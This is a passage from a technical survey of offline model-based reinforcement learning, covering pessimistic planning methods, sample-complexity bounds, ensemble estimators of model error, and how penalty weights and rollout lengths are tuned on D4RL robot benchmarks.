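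In continuous problems the ratio of visits is often very large or infinite. Uehara and Sun therefore prove the theorem with a finer coefficient, which is never larger. This coefficient is the largest ratio, over all candidate models, of the average squared error along the path of π′ to the average squared error on the data. Suppose the only unknown is the friction of the floor, and a wrong value causes the same error at every state and action. The finer coefficient is then 1, even if π′ visits pairs that the data lack, because the friction can be learned from any pair.

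This generalisation relies on the assumption that some candidate model matches the real environment. If none does, J_min may exceed the real return and the argument fails. Ross and Bagnell's older analysis allowed for such a mismatch but required full coverage. CPPO does not need a valid error estimate at every state and action, as MOPO does, but its own assumption is equally hard to check for neural networks.

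### How many samples a finite problem needs

For finite problems, the number of samples that offline learning needs is now known up to constants and logarithms. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present matching upper and lower limits for discounted problems with S states and independently sampled transitions. Finding a policy within ε of the best return takes on the order of

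S C* / [(1 − γ)³ ε²]

transitions, where C* is the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. With S = 100, C* = 2, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, this comes to two million. Uehara and Sun's result for finite problems with A actions has S²A in place of S and (1 − γ)⁴ in place of (1 − γ)³. With ten actions it gives 200 billion, although the difference may lie in the proof rather than in the algorithm.

Pessimistic value iteration reaches the smaller number when its penalty takes account of variance. Apart from constants and logarithms, the penalty at a pair with N records is

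√(Var[V(s′)]/N) + 1/[(1 − γ)N]

where the variance is over the next states that the fitted model predicts. A simpler penalty of 1/[(1 − γ)√N] treats every pair as though its next-state values varied over the whole possible range, and its guarantee is generally weaker. The algorithm does not need to know C*.

In problems with many states, the required number of samples can be smaller than S²A, the number of transition probabilities in the model, so a learner can find a good policy with too little data to estimate the whole environment. Chen and colleagues also analyse a pessimistic form of Q-learning that uses no model. Their bound for it is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

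### RAMBO: training the model against the policy

CPPO is hard to run, because nobody knows how to search a large class of neural networks for the worst model within the constraint. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, approximate the search by gradient descent. Their method, robust adversarial model-based offline reinforcement learning (RAMBO), first fits an ensemble of Gaussian models as MBPO does. It then alternates between two updates:

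1. **Policy update.** The policy generates short rollouts in the current model, and SAC trains the critic and the policy as in MBPO, which raises the policy's value.
2. **Model update.** Gradient descent changes the model to lower the policy's value while keeping the recorded transitions likely. The loss is w·V(π) − E_D[log T̂(s′,r|s,a)], where V(π) is the policy's value in the model and w sets the strength of the adversarial term.

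The gradient of the second term comes from a batch of real transitions. For the first term, RAMBO simulates the policy in the model and compares each imagined outcome with the critic's expectation:

advantage = r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)

The update makes outcomes with a positive advantage less likely and those with a negative advantage more likely. If the critic values an action at 50, the update shifts the model's probability away from a next state that would give an estimated return of 60 and towards one that would give 5. This is the usual policy-gradient calculation, with the model in place of the policy and next states in place of actions.

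Rigter and colleagues set the adversarial weight w to 0.0003 on most datasets. This is small enough that the likelihood term dominates where there are data and the adversarial term dominates elsewhere. It also limits how quickly the model becomes pessimistic. An exact solution over an unrestricted class of models could make every unrecorded action lead straight to the worst state, which would be as severe as MOReL's HALT.

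The lower bound from the max-min problem does not apply to RAMBO, because the algorithm replaces the constraint with a fixed weight and the total variation distance with a likelihood, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the worst model. The model update also uses the critic's value estimates, so errors in those estimates can move the model in the wrong direction.

The adversarial term helped overall in experiments. Across 12 D4RL robot datasets, RAMBO's normalised scores added up to 826.2, compared with 694.4 when Rigter and colleagues kept the rollout lengths and set w to zero. The comparison favours RAMBO somewhat, because they reported the best of three settings for each dataset, one of which had w = 0. That setting scored highest on some datasets, so plain model-based training worked better there than training against an adversary.

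On a small problem with one-dimensional states and actions, RAMBO's average return was 1.49 and COMBO's was 1.41. COMBO's value updates created local peaks in the critic that lasted throughout training, and the policy could get stuck on them. RAMBO's critic started out optimistic and gradually became pessimistic, which made its policy less likely to get stuck.

### A penalty as a soft worst case

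Penalizing departures from the fitted model, instead of strictly limiting them, can approximate the same max-min problem. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, call this a soft robust MDP. At each step, an imaginary adversary may replace the next-state distribution P with any other distribution P′, but doing so adds to the return a penalty that depends on how far P′ is from P. A penalty of zero inside a set and infinity outside it recovers the strict worst case.

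One common price is η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are equal. The adversary's problem then has an exact solution:

min over P′ of {E_P′[V(s′)] + η KL(P′‖P)} = −η ln E_P[exp(−V(s′)/η)]

For large η, the right-hand side is approximately

E_P[V(s′)] − Var_P[V(s′)]/(2η)

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses this approximation to connect uncertainty penalties with robust planning. The worst-case value becomes the expected value minus a penalty. A smaller η restricts the adversary's KL divergence less, so the penalty has a larger weight. If the adversary has a fixed KL budget ε at each step, choosing the best η gives a penalty of √(2ε Var[V(s′)]), which is proportional to a standard deviation, like MOBILE's penalty.

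The approximation can fail badly when the penalty is large. Suppose the next state is worth either 60 or 5 with equal probability, so the mean is 32.5 and the variance is about 756.

| Price η | Exact soft worst case | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.8 | 28.7 |
| 10 | 11.9 | −5.3 |

Subtracting a penalty can lower the value below that of the worst possible outcome. This happens at η = 10, where the penalised value is below 5, the value of the worst outcome. The value under the adversary never falls below the worst outcome, because the adversary can only move probability between possible outcomes.

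Another difference is that MOPO's penalty lowers the reward but leaves the imagined transitions unchanged, while an adversary changes where rollouts go. The soft worst case, like MOBILE's penalty, is unaffected by differences between next states of equal value. MOPO's penalty and the soft worst case both treat each state-action pair separately. CPPO instead has one budget for the whole dataset, so a candidate model that distorts one well-recorded pair can distort the others less.

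The connection also depends on what P stands for. In the derivation in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, P is the real dynamics, so the variance is aleatoric. Both the variance and the penalty would be zero on the deterministic D4RL robots. The paper instead uses the variance across an ensemble, which includes epistemic uncertainty. This is a reasonable way to build a penalty, but the robustness result does not prove that the ensemble's spread covers the real environment.

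### Planning over a belief about the dynamics

Planning for the strict worst case ignores how plausible each model is. If model A in the opening table had a 90% chance of being right, leaning would have an expected return of 73, but the max-min policy would still walk upright. A Bayesian approach plans with a belief, which is a probability distribution over models. Uehara and Sun proposed a version that repeatedly draws a model from the belief and improves the policy slightly in that model. Its guarantee holds on average over the prior belief rather than in the worst case.

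Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, combine a belief with pessimism. Their method, PhyB, trains a large pool of dynamics models and repeatedly draws N of them at random. For a given state and action, it calculates qᵢ, the expected value of the next state and action under model i, and keeps the k models with the lowest values. It weights these models by

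αᵢ ∝ exp(−qᵢ/b)

and trains the critic on the target r + γ Σ αᵢqᵢ. The temperature b controls how strongly the weights favour the lowest values. With b = 0.33, the default, and three models whose values are 50, 50.5 and 52, the weights are about 82%, 18% and 0.2%, and the weighted value is 50.09. The plain average is 50.83. Keeping only the lowest model, k = 1, gives a worst case over the sampled models.

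PhyB's pessimism comes from which models enter the average and how much weight each one gets, so it doesn't subtract a separate uncertainty term at each state and action. The exponential weights have the same form as the KL adversary's solution, but they apply to whole models instead of individual next states. PhyB also keeps each new policy close to the previous one, which, in the theory, ensures that the objective never gets worse between iterations.

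The belief is Bayesian only in a loose sense. Two models that fit the data equally well receive different weights if one predicts a lower value, so the weights reflect caution as well as evidence. The policy also doesn't use its history to infer which model is correct, unlike the policy in NEUBAY, a Bayesian method without a pessimistic penalty.

Even when the ensemble is certain to contain the true model, the theorem of Lin and colleagues allows their objective to overestimate the real return by up to bγ ln k/(1 − γ), which is about 53 for their defaults of b = 0.33 and k = 5 with γ = 0.99. The theorem therefore does not quite support their description of the objective as a strict lower bound in this case. In the three-model example, the estimate of 50.09 is too high if the model with value 50 is the true one.

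The experiments support averaging over several models. When Lin and colleagues replaced the weighted average with a single model from the pessimistic subset, the score fell from 109.4 to 97.6 on the Hopper medium dataset and from 95.5 to 81.3 on the Walker2d medium dataset. Milder pessimism also scored higher on the medium-expert datasets. With N = 10, raising k from 4 to 8 increased the HalfCheetah score from 95.5 to 111.2. Sampling five models and using all of them gave 113.9.

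They also tested PhyB on a task with real randomness, in which an agent must sell a currency holding while the exchange rate fluctuates. PhyB scored 101.6 and MOPO scored 64.7, which fits the concern that MOPO's penalty treats ordinary randomness as model error. But RAMBO scored 99.6 and TD3+BC, which has no dynamics model, scored 100.4, so the result isn't strong evidence that a belief over models is necessary. PhyB's training time grows in proportion to N, because every value update requires a prediction from each sampled model.

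## Estimating where the model is wrong

MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all need an estimate of the dynamics model's error at state-action pairs that may not be in the dataset. The real next state is unknown for those pairs, so the algorithm has to estimate the error from something it can compute, usually the predictions of an ensemble. A useful estimate ranks transitions correctly by error, so that the penalty applies mainly to the inaccurate ones. It should also be roughly the right size, because MOPO subtracts it from the reward.

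### Six estimators from one ensemble

Lu and colleagues compared six formulas. In the table, network i of N predicts a next state with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, μ̄ is the average of the means, and T̂ᵢ is the network's whole predicted distribution.

| Estimator | Formula | Uncertainty it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | maxᵢ ‖σᵢ‖ | Aleatoric |
| Largest pairwise disagreement | maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ | Epistemic |
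| Ensemble variance | (1/N) Σ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄² | Both |
| Ensemble standard deviation | Square root of the ensemble variance | Both |
| Log-likelihood variance | Variance over i of log T̂ᵢ(s′) | Mainly epistemic |
| Leave-one-out KL | KL(T̂ᵢ ‖ T̂₋ᵢ) | Mainly epistemic |

MOPO uses the largest predicted standard deviation, and MOReL uses the largest pairwise disagreement. Ensemble variance, which offline model-based methods had rarely used, is the total variance from the opening section. Log-likelihood variance comes from LOMPO, an offline method for image data. LOMPO draws a next state s′ from one network and computes the variance of the log probabilities that all the networks assign to it. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) introduced leave-one-out KL for online learning. This is the KL divergence between one network's prediction and the combined prediction of the others, T̂₋ᵢ.

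Suppose three networks predict a robot's speed at the next step, in metres per second:

| Case | Means | Each network's standard deviation | Largest predicted standard deviation | Largest pairwise disagreement | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, with wide spread | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Disagree, with narrow spread | 1.4, 2.0, 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
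| Agree, with narrow spread | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

When the networks disagree, the ensemble variance is 0.1² + (0.6² + 0² + 0.6²)/3 = 0.25, so the ensemble standard deviation is 0.5. MOPO's estimator does not detect this disagreement, and MOReL's does not detect the wide spread in the top row. The ensemble standard deviation increases with both, but its value does not distinguish between them.

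The two likelihood-based estimators are much less stable. In the middle row, with a sampled speed of 2.0, the log-likelihood variance is 72. Reducing each network's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise this variance to 1,152 but hardly change the ensemble standard deviation. Leave-one-out KL depends on which network the algorithm picks. It is about 4.7 for either outer network and 1.3 for the middle one.

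### Measuring the estimators against a simulator

Lu and colleagues tested the estimators in two ways, both times using the squared error of the predicted next state as the ground truth. In the transfer test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and evaluated them on other datasets for the same robot, collected with different policies.

The replay test resembles offline training more closely. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the model with no penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They ran these policies in the model, loaded each imagined state and action into the simulator, and recorded the true next state. The test therefore focuses on the model errors that policies exploit.

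The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare only how two quantities rank the transitions. A value of 1 means the estimator ranks them exactly as the true error does, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Estimator | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, replay | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
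| Largest pairwise disagreement | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out KL | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The top four estimators perform similarly, so the choice between MOPO's and MOReL's formulas matters less than the dispute over aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would suggest. On HalfCheetah, all four do much worse on exploited errors, which a penalty most needs to catch, than on ordinary unfamiliar data. According to Lu and colleagues, log-likelihood variance fails because likelihoods are sensitive, and leave-one-out KL fails because it comes from online learning, where there is far less data.

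An estimator can rank transitions well and still give a poor penalty, because the penalty also depends on the relative sizes of the estimates. If the ensemble standard deviation is 0.1 at one transition and 1 at another, MOPO's penalty is 10 times larger at the second. Using the variance instead would make it 100 times larger without changing the ranking. Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, is sensitive to this difference. It ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 for MOPO's estimator and from 0.49 to 0.67 for the other three good estimators.

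The size of the penalty also depends on the number of networks. A maximum over networks can only rise as the ensemble grows, while a variance averages over them. Lu and colleagues found that the two ensemble measures changed least as the ensemble grew, which makes it easier to reuse a penalty weight at a different ensemble size.

### Model error is different from distance from the data

In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues labelled the imagined transitions with the largest prediction errors and tested how well each estimator identified them. They then did the same for the transitions farthest from the data, measured from each state-action pair to its nearest neighbour in the dataset. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen labelled transition has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unlabelled one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

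For the top 10% of transitions, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUC of 0.90 for prediction error and 0.79 for distance. For the top 1%, the AUCs were closer, at 0.93 and 0.90. The two weak estimators detected distance better than error.

Within a single rollout, the model's prediction error does not always increase with distance from the recorded data. In one imagined Hopper trajectory, the model predicted badly at a state and action very similar to recorded ones, but accurately at states and actions unlike anything in the data.

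A penalty based on distance would get both cases wrong, letting the policy exploit the bad prediction and discouraging it from using the accurate ones. The second mistake is serious because learning from accurate predictions outside the data is the main reason to train a model. Lu and colleagues suggest that this learning may explain the success of model-based methods, and contrast them with model-free methods that penalise actions for being unfamiliar. The contrast also applies to COMBO, which relies on data density.

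Low uncertainty far from the data is not always justified. Neural networks can map very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation, a problem called feature collapse, and then treat an unfamiliar state as a familiar one. Lu and colleagues noticed that model rollouts tended to move far from the data after a spike in prediction error, so a penalty that is large at the spike may prevent some of this drift.

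### COMBO's regression test

Yu, Kumar and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion when they introduced COMBO. They used two tasks that require behaviour absent from the data. These were halfcheetah-jump, the jumping task from the MOPO paper's ablation, and ant-angle, in which a four-legged robot has to run at a 30-degree angle. They rescaled both MOPO's estimate and the model's true error to lie between 0 and 1, and fitted a straight line from one to the other. The estimate did not predict the error accurately on either task. They suggested that this could be the main reason why MOPO did worse than COMBO on these tasks. On halfcheetah-jump, MOPO's average return was 4,017 and COMBO's was 5,309.

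The two sets of results are compatible. A straight-line fit depends on the size of the errors as well as their ranking. Even in Lu and colleagues' experiments, the Pearson correlation was 0.41 to 0.55, so a line through MOPO's estimates explains only 17% to 30% of the variation in error. The policy also moves further from the recorded behaviour in the COMBO tasks. Yu, Kumar and colleagues plotted only the largest predicted standard deviation, so their test provides little evidence about ensemble disagreement.

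The COMBO paper's regression is stronger than its explanation that poor uncertainty estimates caused MOPO's lower returns. In the MOPO paper's ablation, a penalty that used the model's true error did no better on the jumping task than the practical estimate. If poor estimates had limited MOPO's returns, using the true error should have helped. COMBO's advantage on that task probably has another source, such as its different critic loss or the larger share of real data in each batch.

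### When every network makes the same mistake

An ensemble can be confident and wrong, as when all of Park and Lee's models predicted a path through a wall. Write each network's predicted mean as

μᵢ = true next state + b + eᵢ

where b is an error that all the networks share and eᵢ is network i's own. The disagreement between networks i and j is eᵢ − eⱼ, so b cancels out. In the bottom row of the three-network example, suppose the real speed is 3.0. Every network is wrong by 1.0, ten times its predicted standard deviation, and the pairwise disagreement is zero. Adding more networks of the same kind would not reveal the error.

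Shared errors can come from a model class that is too limited. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, call this model inadequacy and separate it from uncertainty about the parameters. With enough data, all the networks settle on similar best approximations, which may still be wrong. Abbas and colleagues fitted networks to 5,000 points from the curve

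y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x)

An ensemble of networks with three hidden layers fitted the curve well, and its disagreement rose outside the training range, as it should. Networks with a single hidden layer could not follow the curve everywhere, and their disagreement did not reliably show where they failed. When the networks also learned a variance, it tracked the errors within the training range, because a network can reduce its loss by predicting a wide spread where it fits badly.

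This makes the supposedly aleatoric estimator useful even on deterministic robots. Ensemble disagreement can reveal where data is lacking, while learned variance can reveal where the model fits its training data poorly. The ensemble standard deviation includes both, which may be why it ranked errors slightly better than the alternatives. *VIPO* (2025) still uses MOPO's estimator and describes it as covering both kinds of uncertainty. But learned variance does not protect against model errors outside the training data.

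Sharing parts of the network makes agreement even less informative. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, penalise disagreement among five predictors in a model of a four-legged robot. The predictors share one recurrent network and differ only in small output layers. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found that each predictor shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so they can disagree only about information that the shared part carries. In Singh's own versions of the model, the one-step squared error was 7.6 times what the disagreement implied when the predictors shared a network, and 2.6 times when they were fully separate. That comparison used only four test trajectories, and the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total.

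Ensemble disagreement can also miss errors in models that predict in a compressed internal space. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent model behind Dreamer, a family of methods that learn from images. When they started rollouts from unfamiliar states, the imagined trajectories drifted back towards familiar regions of the internal space. Ensemble disagreement then fell, although the trajectories no longer matched the real environment. If the familiar regions contained high rewards, the model overestimated the return. In a similar test, an ensemble that predicted joint positions and velocities directly became unstable, and its disagreement stayed high. The trajectories were only compared visually, but the comparison gives a reason to be cautious about applying results from the D4RL robots to image-based models.

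### Comparing predictions with recorded transitions

SUMO, a search-based estimator, avoids relying on agreement between networks. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *SUMO*, join the state, action and predicted next state into one vector x = (s, a, s′), find its nearest neighbour x_near among the recorded transitions, and calculate

u = log(‖x − x_near‖ + 1)

The uncertainty estimate u comes from the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the recorded transitions. Suppose the dataset shows a robot leaning at 0.10 radians, then at 0.12 after an action. If the model predicts 0.50 from the same state and action, the distance between the predicted and recorded transitions is 0.38 and u is about 0.32. A search that compared only states and actions would find an exact match and give a distance of zero.

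Qiao and colleagues tested SUMO with a method similar to Lu and colleagues' replay test, using 10,000 imagined transitions for each of 15 D4RL datasets. SUMO had the highest Spearman correlation on 11 of them, with values between 0.73 and 0.88. Correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.79 for MOPO's estimator and from 0.58 to 0.85 for MOReL's, and never exceeded 0.22 for leave-one-out KL. Qiao and colleagues did not compare SUMO with the ensemble standard deviation, Lu and colleagues' best estimator.

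Much of SUMO's correlation depends on including the predicted next state. Across six datasets, the correlation averaged 0.83 with the full vector but only 0.63 with the state and action alone. MOPO's and MOReL's estimators averaged 0.69 and 0.70 on the same datasets, so measuring only how far the state and action are from the data did worse than either, which fits Lu and colleagues' distinction.

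SUMO still has some of the weaknesses of a distance measure. It gives a high uncertainty estimate to a correct prediction in an unfamiliar region, because no recorded transition resembles it. The test rollouts lasted 100 steps, and both prediction error and distance from the data tend to grow during a rollout, so some of the correlation may reflect how long a rollout has run.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether combining disagreement with distance from the training data ranks prediction errors better than disagreement alone in models of a simulated cheetah. In one family of models, disagreement ranked errors well on data from a task policy, with a correlation of 0.68, but poorly on data from random behaviour, with a correlation of 0.03. Averaging disagreement with distance slightly improved the overall ranking in that family. In two other families,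 the same formula lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.76 and from 0.42 to 0.39, and distance alone did much worse than disagreement.

### The size of the estimate

Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl replaced the ensemble with a single network for each coordinate of the next state. In *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each of these networks receives the current state, the action and the coordinates already predicted:

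T̂(s′|s,a) = T̂₁(s′₁|s,a) · T̂₂(s′₂|s′₁,s,a) · …

This autoregressive model can represent dependence between coordinates, such as a joint's angle and its velocity, whereas an ordinary Gaussian model with a separate variance for each coordinate treats them as independent. The autoregressive model's learned standard deviation serves as the penalty. Benechehab and colleagues argue that this makes sense in a deterministic environment, where all prediction error comes from limited data or a limited model.

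Benechehab and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well the predicted distributions match the actual outcomes. On held-out data from Hopper's medium dataset, the calibration error was 0.056 for the autoregressive model and 0.233 for the ensemble, where 0 is perfect. The ensemble predicted larger errors than it made. The researchers suggest that each network's own variance was already about right, so adding the disagreement between networks made the total too large.

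With MOPO's algorithm, the autoregressive model scored 67.0 on that dataset and the ensemble scored 14.1. The autoregressive model also scored higher on the medium-replay and medium-expert data, and the two were level on the random data. The evidence covers only one robot and three training runs per result, and Benechehab and colleagues used real returns to pick the best policy from each run. The autoregressive model's ten-step predictions were less accurate than the ensemble's on the random and medium-expert data but more accurate on the other two datasets, so its advantage may not carry over to long rollouts.

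Singh's test of the released four-legged robot model found the opposite error. At a single step, the average error was 8.3 times the disagreement, and only 16% of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian. Disagreement still ranked errors very well over 100 steps, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, and did better than counting the steps. Different measurements may partly explain why this result differs from that of Benechehab and colleagues. Singh measured disagreement alone, in an ensemble with a shared network, while Benechehab and colleagues' figure for the ensemble included each network's learned variance.

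Learned variance would not have helped in Singh's case. The released code trains on the squared error of a value sampled from the predicted Gaussian, whose expected value for a true outcome y is

(μ − y)² + σ²

This loss is smallest when σ = 0, whatever the mean, so training pushes the predicted spread towards zero. MOPO's estimator, applied to this model, would give almost no uncertainty anywhere. A likelihood loss avoids this problem because it heavily penalises a narrow spread around a wrong mean.

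A larger penalty weight could make up for a constant shortfall, but this one grew with the number of steps. To cover 68% of the errors, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 over 100 steps. Part of the increase arises because the code feeds the average prediction back to all five predictors, so their differences never accumulate. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. MOPO's penalty only has to cover the error of each step, so the one-step shortfall is more directly relevant. Singh trained no policies, so it is unknown how much the wrong scale reduces a policy's return.

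## Choosing the penalty weight and the rollout length

The penalty weight λ sets how cautious the policy should be, but it also has to correct for the scale of the uncertainty estimate. A weight of 5 can be severe with one estimator and negligible with another. If the estimate averages 0.1, raising λ by 1 lowers the reward by an average of 0.1 per step, which adds up to a loss of 10 in discounted return at γ = 0.99.

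### How the settings interact

A weight tuned for one uncertainty estimator does not fit another, and rescaling the weight may not fix the mismatch. In the earlier example of three networks predicting a robot's speed, the ensemble standard deviation was 0.5 where the networks disagreed and 0.1 where they agreed closely. With λ = 5, the penalties are 2.5 and 0.5. Switching to the ensemble variance changes the estimates to 0.25 and 0.01. Raising λ to 10 restores the larger penalty, but the smaller one is then 0.1 instead of 0.5. Restoring the smaller penalty as well would take a weight of 50, which would raise the larger one to 12.5.

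Lu and colleagues measured this difference in shape with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far more extreme than the rest. On their replayed Hopper rollouts, the kurtosis was 2.9 for MOPO's estimator, 9.1 for the ensemble standard deviation and 25.4 for the ensemble variance. The variance never led to high scores on Hopper, but it gave significant gains on HalfCheetah. Lu and colleagues suggest that the shape of the penalty may matter as much as how well it tracks the error.

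The number of networks also affects the weight if the estimator takes a maximum over them. MOPO uses five networks to generate transitions but all seven to calculate the penalty, so a user can choose the two numbers separately. Lu and colleagues found no best number of networks for the penalty, because adding networks could improve or worsen its match with the true error, depending on the robot, the dataset and the estimator. Sometimes adding networks improved the ranking of transitions but weakened the linear relationship between the penalty and the error, especially with MOPO's estimator.

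The rollout length h determines how much the policy can exploit the model. Longer rollouts supply more data from the states the current policy would reach, but are also more likely to include a bad prediction. If each step has a 1% chance of a large error, about 5% of five-step rollouts contain one, compared with 33% of 40-step rollouts. Lu and colleagues recommend longer rollouts with larger penalties, because a rollout can recover after a spike in error. The original MOPO experiments on D4RL did not cover this combination, because they used only the values 1 and 5 for both λ and h, except on two datasets where λ took other values.

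### A wider search

Lu and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to search rollout lengths from 1 to 50, up to 15 networks, six uncertainty estimators and a wide range of penalty weights. This method fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings already tried and uses it to choose the next ones. Each trial trained one policy for 300 epochs. The search took about 200 hours on one graphics processor for each dataset, or roughly 2,400 hours for all 12. They then trained policies with the chosen settings for 1,000 epochs and averaged the scores over four runs.

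In the table, "predicted" means MOPO's estimator, the largest predicted standard deviation. The original settings used this estimator with seven networks, and the scores for those settings come from Lu and colleagues' own implementation.

| Dataset | Original λ, h | Score | Tuned λ, h | Networks | Tuned estimator | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 0.5, 5 | 32.7 | 6.64, 12 | 10 | Ensemble standard deviation | 31.7 |
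| HalfCheetah medium | 1, 1 | 46.5 | 5.92, 6 | 12 | Ensemble variance | 45.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 1, 5 | 52.8 | 0.96, 37 | 11 | Ensemble variance | 58.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 1, 5 | 67.6 | 4.56, 5 | 7 | Predicted | 104.2 |
| Hopper random | 1, 5 | 4.2 | 4.46, 47 | 6 | Ensemble standard deviation | 12.1 |
| Hopper medium | 5, 5 | 17.3 | 37.28, 42 | 7 | Ensemble standard deviation | 69.3 |
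| Hopper medium-replay | 1, 5 | 66.7 | 5.90, 5 | 7 | Predicted | 90.8 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 1, 5 | 24.9 | 39.08, 43 | 12 | Predicted | 105.8 |
| Walker2d random | 1, 1 | 13.6 | 0.21, 12 | 10 | Ensemble variance | 21.7 |
| Walker2d medium | 5, 5 | −0.1 | 5.28, 14 | 8 | Ensemble standard deviation | 79.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 1, 1 | 37.6 | 2.48, 47 | 13 | Ensemble standard deviation | 65.8 |
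| Walker2d medium-expert | 2, 1 | 46.2 | 0.99, 37 | 12 | Ensemble standard deviation | 97.1 |
| Average | | 34.2 | | | | 65.2 |

The average score nearly doubled, and the improvement was statistically significant on nine of the 12 datasets. With tuning, a MOPO-style method matched the published averages for COMBO (64.1) and MOReL (64.4), although MOReL's score came from a later release of the data with better Hopper trajectories.

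On Hopper's medium-expert dataset, the tuned version kept MOPO's estimator, so the rise from 24.9 to 105.8 came from the weight, the rollout length and the number of networks. On HalfCheetah medium-expert and Hopper medium-replay, only λ changed of these three settings, from 1 to about 5 or 6, and the scores rose by 37 and 24 points. The original search had included λ = 5 for both datasets but selected 1. It averaged only three training runs per setting, and scores at λ = 1 varied widely between runs, so it may have missed the better weight by chance. Lu and colleagues also changed the length of training, which could have changed the best weight.

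The chosen settings only partly support the advice to combine long rollouts with large penalties. Two Hopper datasets follow it, with weights near 40 and rollouts of more than 40 steps, but three other datasets use rollouts of 37 or 47 steps with weights below 2.5. These weights are hard to compare because they belong to different estimators. The search also changed several settings at once, so for most rows it is unclear which change mattered.

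MOPO's published score on Walker2d medium was 17.8, but Lu and colleagues obtained −0.1 with the same settings, and they cite an earlier paper that found the same disparity. The published result had a standard deviation of 19.3 across six runs, so the original policies were also unreliable. Most of the other scores Lu and colleagues obtained were close to the published ones. Measured against the published scores, the average gain is 28.5 points instead of 31.

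Some details of the search are uncertain. The paper gives a range of 1 to 100 for λ, yet three of the chosen weights are below 1. In its appendix, the best settings listed for six datasets with a simulated robot hand are all identical to rows in the table for the running robots, which looks like a copying error. Tuning raised the scores on all six datasets, for example from 15.1 to 50.6 on expert data for a pen-turning task. The model-free method CQL scored 107.0 on that data and clearly did worse than the tuned method on only one of the six datasets. Lu and colleagues suspect that the learned model does not capture the sparse rewards of these tasks, a problem that a better penalty weight would not solve.

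### Adjusting the weight automatically

To avoid choosing λ separately for each dataset, Lu and colleagues let the algorithm adjust it during training. The user sets a target Λ, and at each epoch the algorithm updates λ with the loss

J(λ) = E[log λ · (Λ − λu(s,a))]

The loss is apparently meant to make the average penalty equal to the target, which gives λ = Λ/E[u]. With Λ = 1 and an average estimate of 0.2, the weight is 5. If another estimator gives values twice as large, the weight falls to 2.5 and the penalties stay the same. The paper describes minimising this loss, but the printed formula has no minimum because it falls without limit both as λ approaches zero and as λ grows. The sign is probably a misprint. In the experiments, the weight started at 1, tended to converge within 50 epochs and then remained stable.

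This rule corrects the scale of an estimator but not its shape. The user still has to choose Λ, which is in units of reward. If every reward in a task doubled, Λ would have to double to keep the same balance between reward and penalty.

Lu and colleagues tested one setting on all 12 datasets, with Λ = 1, 20-step rollouts, ten networks and the ensemble standard deviation. It averaged 49.0 and achieved nearly half the improvement of the full search. The general choices still drew on comparisons with the simulator for HalfCheetah and Hopper, so Walker2d was the only robot outside that analysis. They also tried Λ = 0.5 with 10-step rollouts. Taking the better of the two settings for each dataset gave an average of 57.8, but a user would need real returns to know which was better.

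*UNIQ* (2026) takes a different approach to adaptive pessimism, in a method that trains its critic directly on the dataset. It uses conformal calibration, a family of techniques that set error margins from a predictor's mistakes on held-out data. The penalty enters the Bellman target through the value of the next state:

r + γ[V̄(s′) − κσ(s′)]

Here V̄ is the ensemble's value estimate, σ is its disagreement and κ is the penalty weight. As in MOBILE, σ is already in units of return, but the results are still sensitive to κ because bootstrapping carries each penalty back to earlier states. If σ = 1 everywhere, κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalties lower the estimated value by 99 in total.

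### Tuning in the real environment

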